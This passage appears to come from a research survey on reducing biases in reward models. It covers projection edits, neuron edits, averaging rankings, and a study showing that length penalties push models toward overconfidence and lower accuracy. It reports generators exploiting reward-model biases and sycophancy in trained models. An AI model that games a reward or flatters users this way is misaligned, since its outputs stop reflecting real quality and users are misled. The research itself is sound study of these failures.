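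edited h = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes everything along that direction. Suppose h contains only two numbers, one for content and one for formatting, with weights of 1 and 0.4. A formatted answer (2, 1) scores 2.4, and a plain one (2, 0) scores 2.0. Setting the formatting number to zero gives both a score of 2.0. In a real model, the formatting direction may also carry information about content, which the edit would remove too.

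The method reduced biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty, and in three of the five reward models it also reduced a preference for answer options in certain positions. Average accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers applied all three edits. In tests where a reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the edits reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04.

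Fein and colleagues could not use this method to reduce sycophantic agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. They also consider the preference for particular language models' styles too complex for a single direction to capture.

The right correction strength, α, differs between reward models. In one test, answers came with a label of low, medium or high confidence, and a good reward model should favor high confidence only when the answer is correct. Setting α to 1 raised the correlation between the favored label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

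Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons in reward models. Using 500 examples, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. When a model scores an answer, they set those neurons to their median values so that these features affect the score less. This changes 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model, GRM, and 0.085% in another, FsfairX.

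The edit avoided the large losses caused by the length curve, but its benefits were small. When the better answer was shorter, accuracy rose by about 0.1 points for both models. When the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, accuracy rose by one point for FsfairX and stayed the same for GRM. Results for bold text did not change, and accuracy fell by about one point when the better answer had fewer paragraphs.

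### Averaging opposite tastes

Reward models can be combined without first identifying the bias. Yuan and colleagues used nine reward models to rank the same 16 inpainted pictures, then averaged each picture's ranks. The pictures with the best and worst averages became a training pair. If one of two models ranks a picture first and the other ranks it ninth, its average rank is 5, which is worse than that of a picture both rank third. Ranks can also be averaged even when the models score on different scales.

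Training with the combination produced pictures less vivid than HPSv2's and less muted than PickScore's. GPT-4's color rating for BrushNet's pictures was 78.5 with the combination, about three-quarters of the way from the PickScore rating to the HPSv2 rating, which suggests that the other scorers mostly favored vivid color too. For overall quality on the main benchmark, the combination came within 0.6 points of the better single reward model for each generator. A developer could therefore get nearly the best result without knowing in advance which reward model suited the generator.

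Averaging reward models' scores cancels only opposite biases. If one model adds 0.4 points for vivid color and another subtracts 0.4, the average bonus is zero, but if they add 0.4 and 0.2 for attractive faces, the average bonus is 0.3. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites research on text in which combining models reduced exploitation of the reward but did not eliminate it, because the models shared errors. Yuan and colleagues found that generators could still exploit their simple average, so they developed a calibrated version to reduce this.

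### Does the bias move somewhere else?

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) raises the main objection to these corrections. When a developer stops rewarding one feature, optimization pressure can shift to other features that correlate with it. For example, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about ten tokens long, so a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens lowers an answer's score by 0.8 points for including it, even when the doubt is justified. Training a model to write shorter answers can therefore also teach it to sound more confident.

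They tested this by training a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure after training | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
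| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty clearly caused the changes. It is less clear whether the shift toward confidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers may also have left the model less room to reason.

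The experiment also tested bias correction under unfavorable conditions. Lamparth and colleagues chose the size of the penalty instead of fitting it to the reward model's bias. Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model already penalized padding in math answers, so an extra penalty may have worsened an existing overcorrection.

The evidence that penalizing length pushes models toward agreeing with users is weaker. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favor them. But in the training experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

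Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't always reveal substitution. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test results but start with different generators. After training, the correction succeeds in one case, succeeds with side effects in another, shifts the bias in the third and overcorrects in the fourth. Even someone who knew the true quality of every test answer couldn't tell the cases apart, because training leads each generator to produce answers that differ from those in the test. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common. The remedy is to train generators or select answers with both the original and corrected rewards, then compare the resulting answers for quality, length, confidence and sycophancy.

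None of the 30 published works surveyed on correcting biases reports all of this, though that doesn't mean the corrections failed. Twelve works found that quality improved after optimization but did not report enough about other features to rule out substitution. Five works reported that quality fell in at least one setting.

When Lamparth and colleagues tested the length curve from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest reward models all ended up favoring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. Only comparisons within a prompt matter when a reward model picks the best answer, so a correction can fail even when it lowers the overall correlation. Mannering and colleagues'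 correlations for attractive faces also combine different prompts, so they could hide a similar problem.

Some evidence suggests that correcting several biases together can avoid replacing one with another. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit the weights that convert h into a score. For each new dataset, their method selects features that strongly affect the scores and reduces the reward model's dependence on several at once. They then train two language models with the original and edited versions of a reward model.

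Training Qwen3-4B with the original reward increased its average response length from 274 to 331 words, while training with the edited reward increased it to only 285. Its sycophancy rating rose from 0.06 to 0.08 with the original reward and fell to 0.04 with the edited one. Results for a Llama model were similar, and judged quality was about the same or better with the edited reward. However, the AI judge did not rate confidence, the feature that increased in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

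### What a correction can't supply

Some features can be a bias for one prompt and a requirement for another. Suppose the longer answer wins 80 of 100 pairs for essay prompts and 50 of 100 pairs for simple questions, for a total of 130 wins and 70 losses. If a developer balances the data by discarding 60 of those wins at random, the longer answer wins about 68% of the remaining essay pairs and 35% of the remaining pairs for simple questions. The data now understates the value of length in essays and favors shorter answers to simple questions, where annotators had no preference.

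According to Fein and colleagues, *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) observes that existing corrections for length often overcorrect, which leads to poor performance in later use. The paper proposes an adaptive correction that does not treat all length as bias.

All of these corrections except averaging also require someone to name the feature and measure it. Mannering and colleagues needed a network to estimate attractiveness, and Shinoda and colleagues counted exclamation marks. Nobody would have thought to subtract points for unrequested people in a picture until they noticed that a generator kept adding them. Asking annotators about fidelity could reduce several such biases without anyone having to list them, though the experiment with faces suggests that some would remain.

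A correction also cannot recover a judgment that annotators never made. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared people's preferences between answers to medical questions with separate ratings of the same answers. The preferred answers tended to be longer, but preference was negatively associated with the ratings most relevant to safety. Subtracting the effect of length from a score trained on those preferences would show which answer people prefer at equal length, but not which is safer. Developers need safety ratings for at least some of the answers to determine that.
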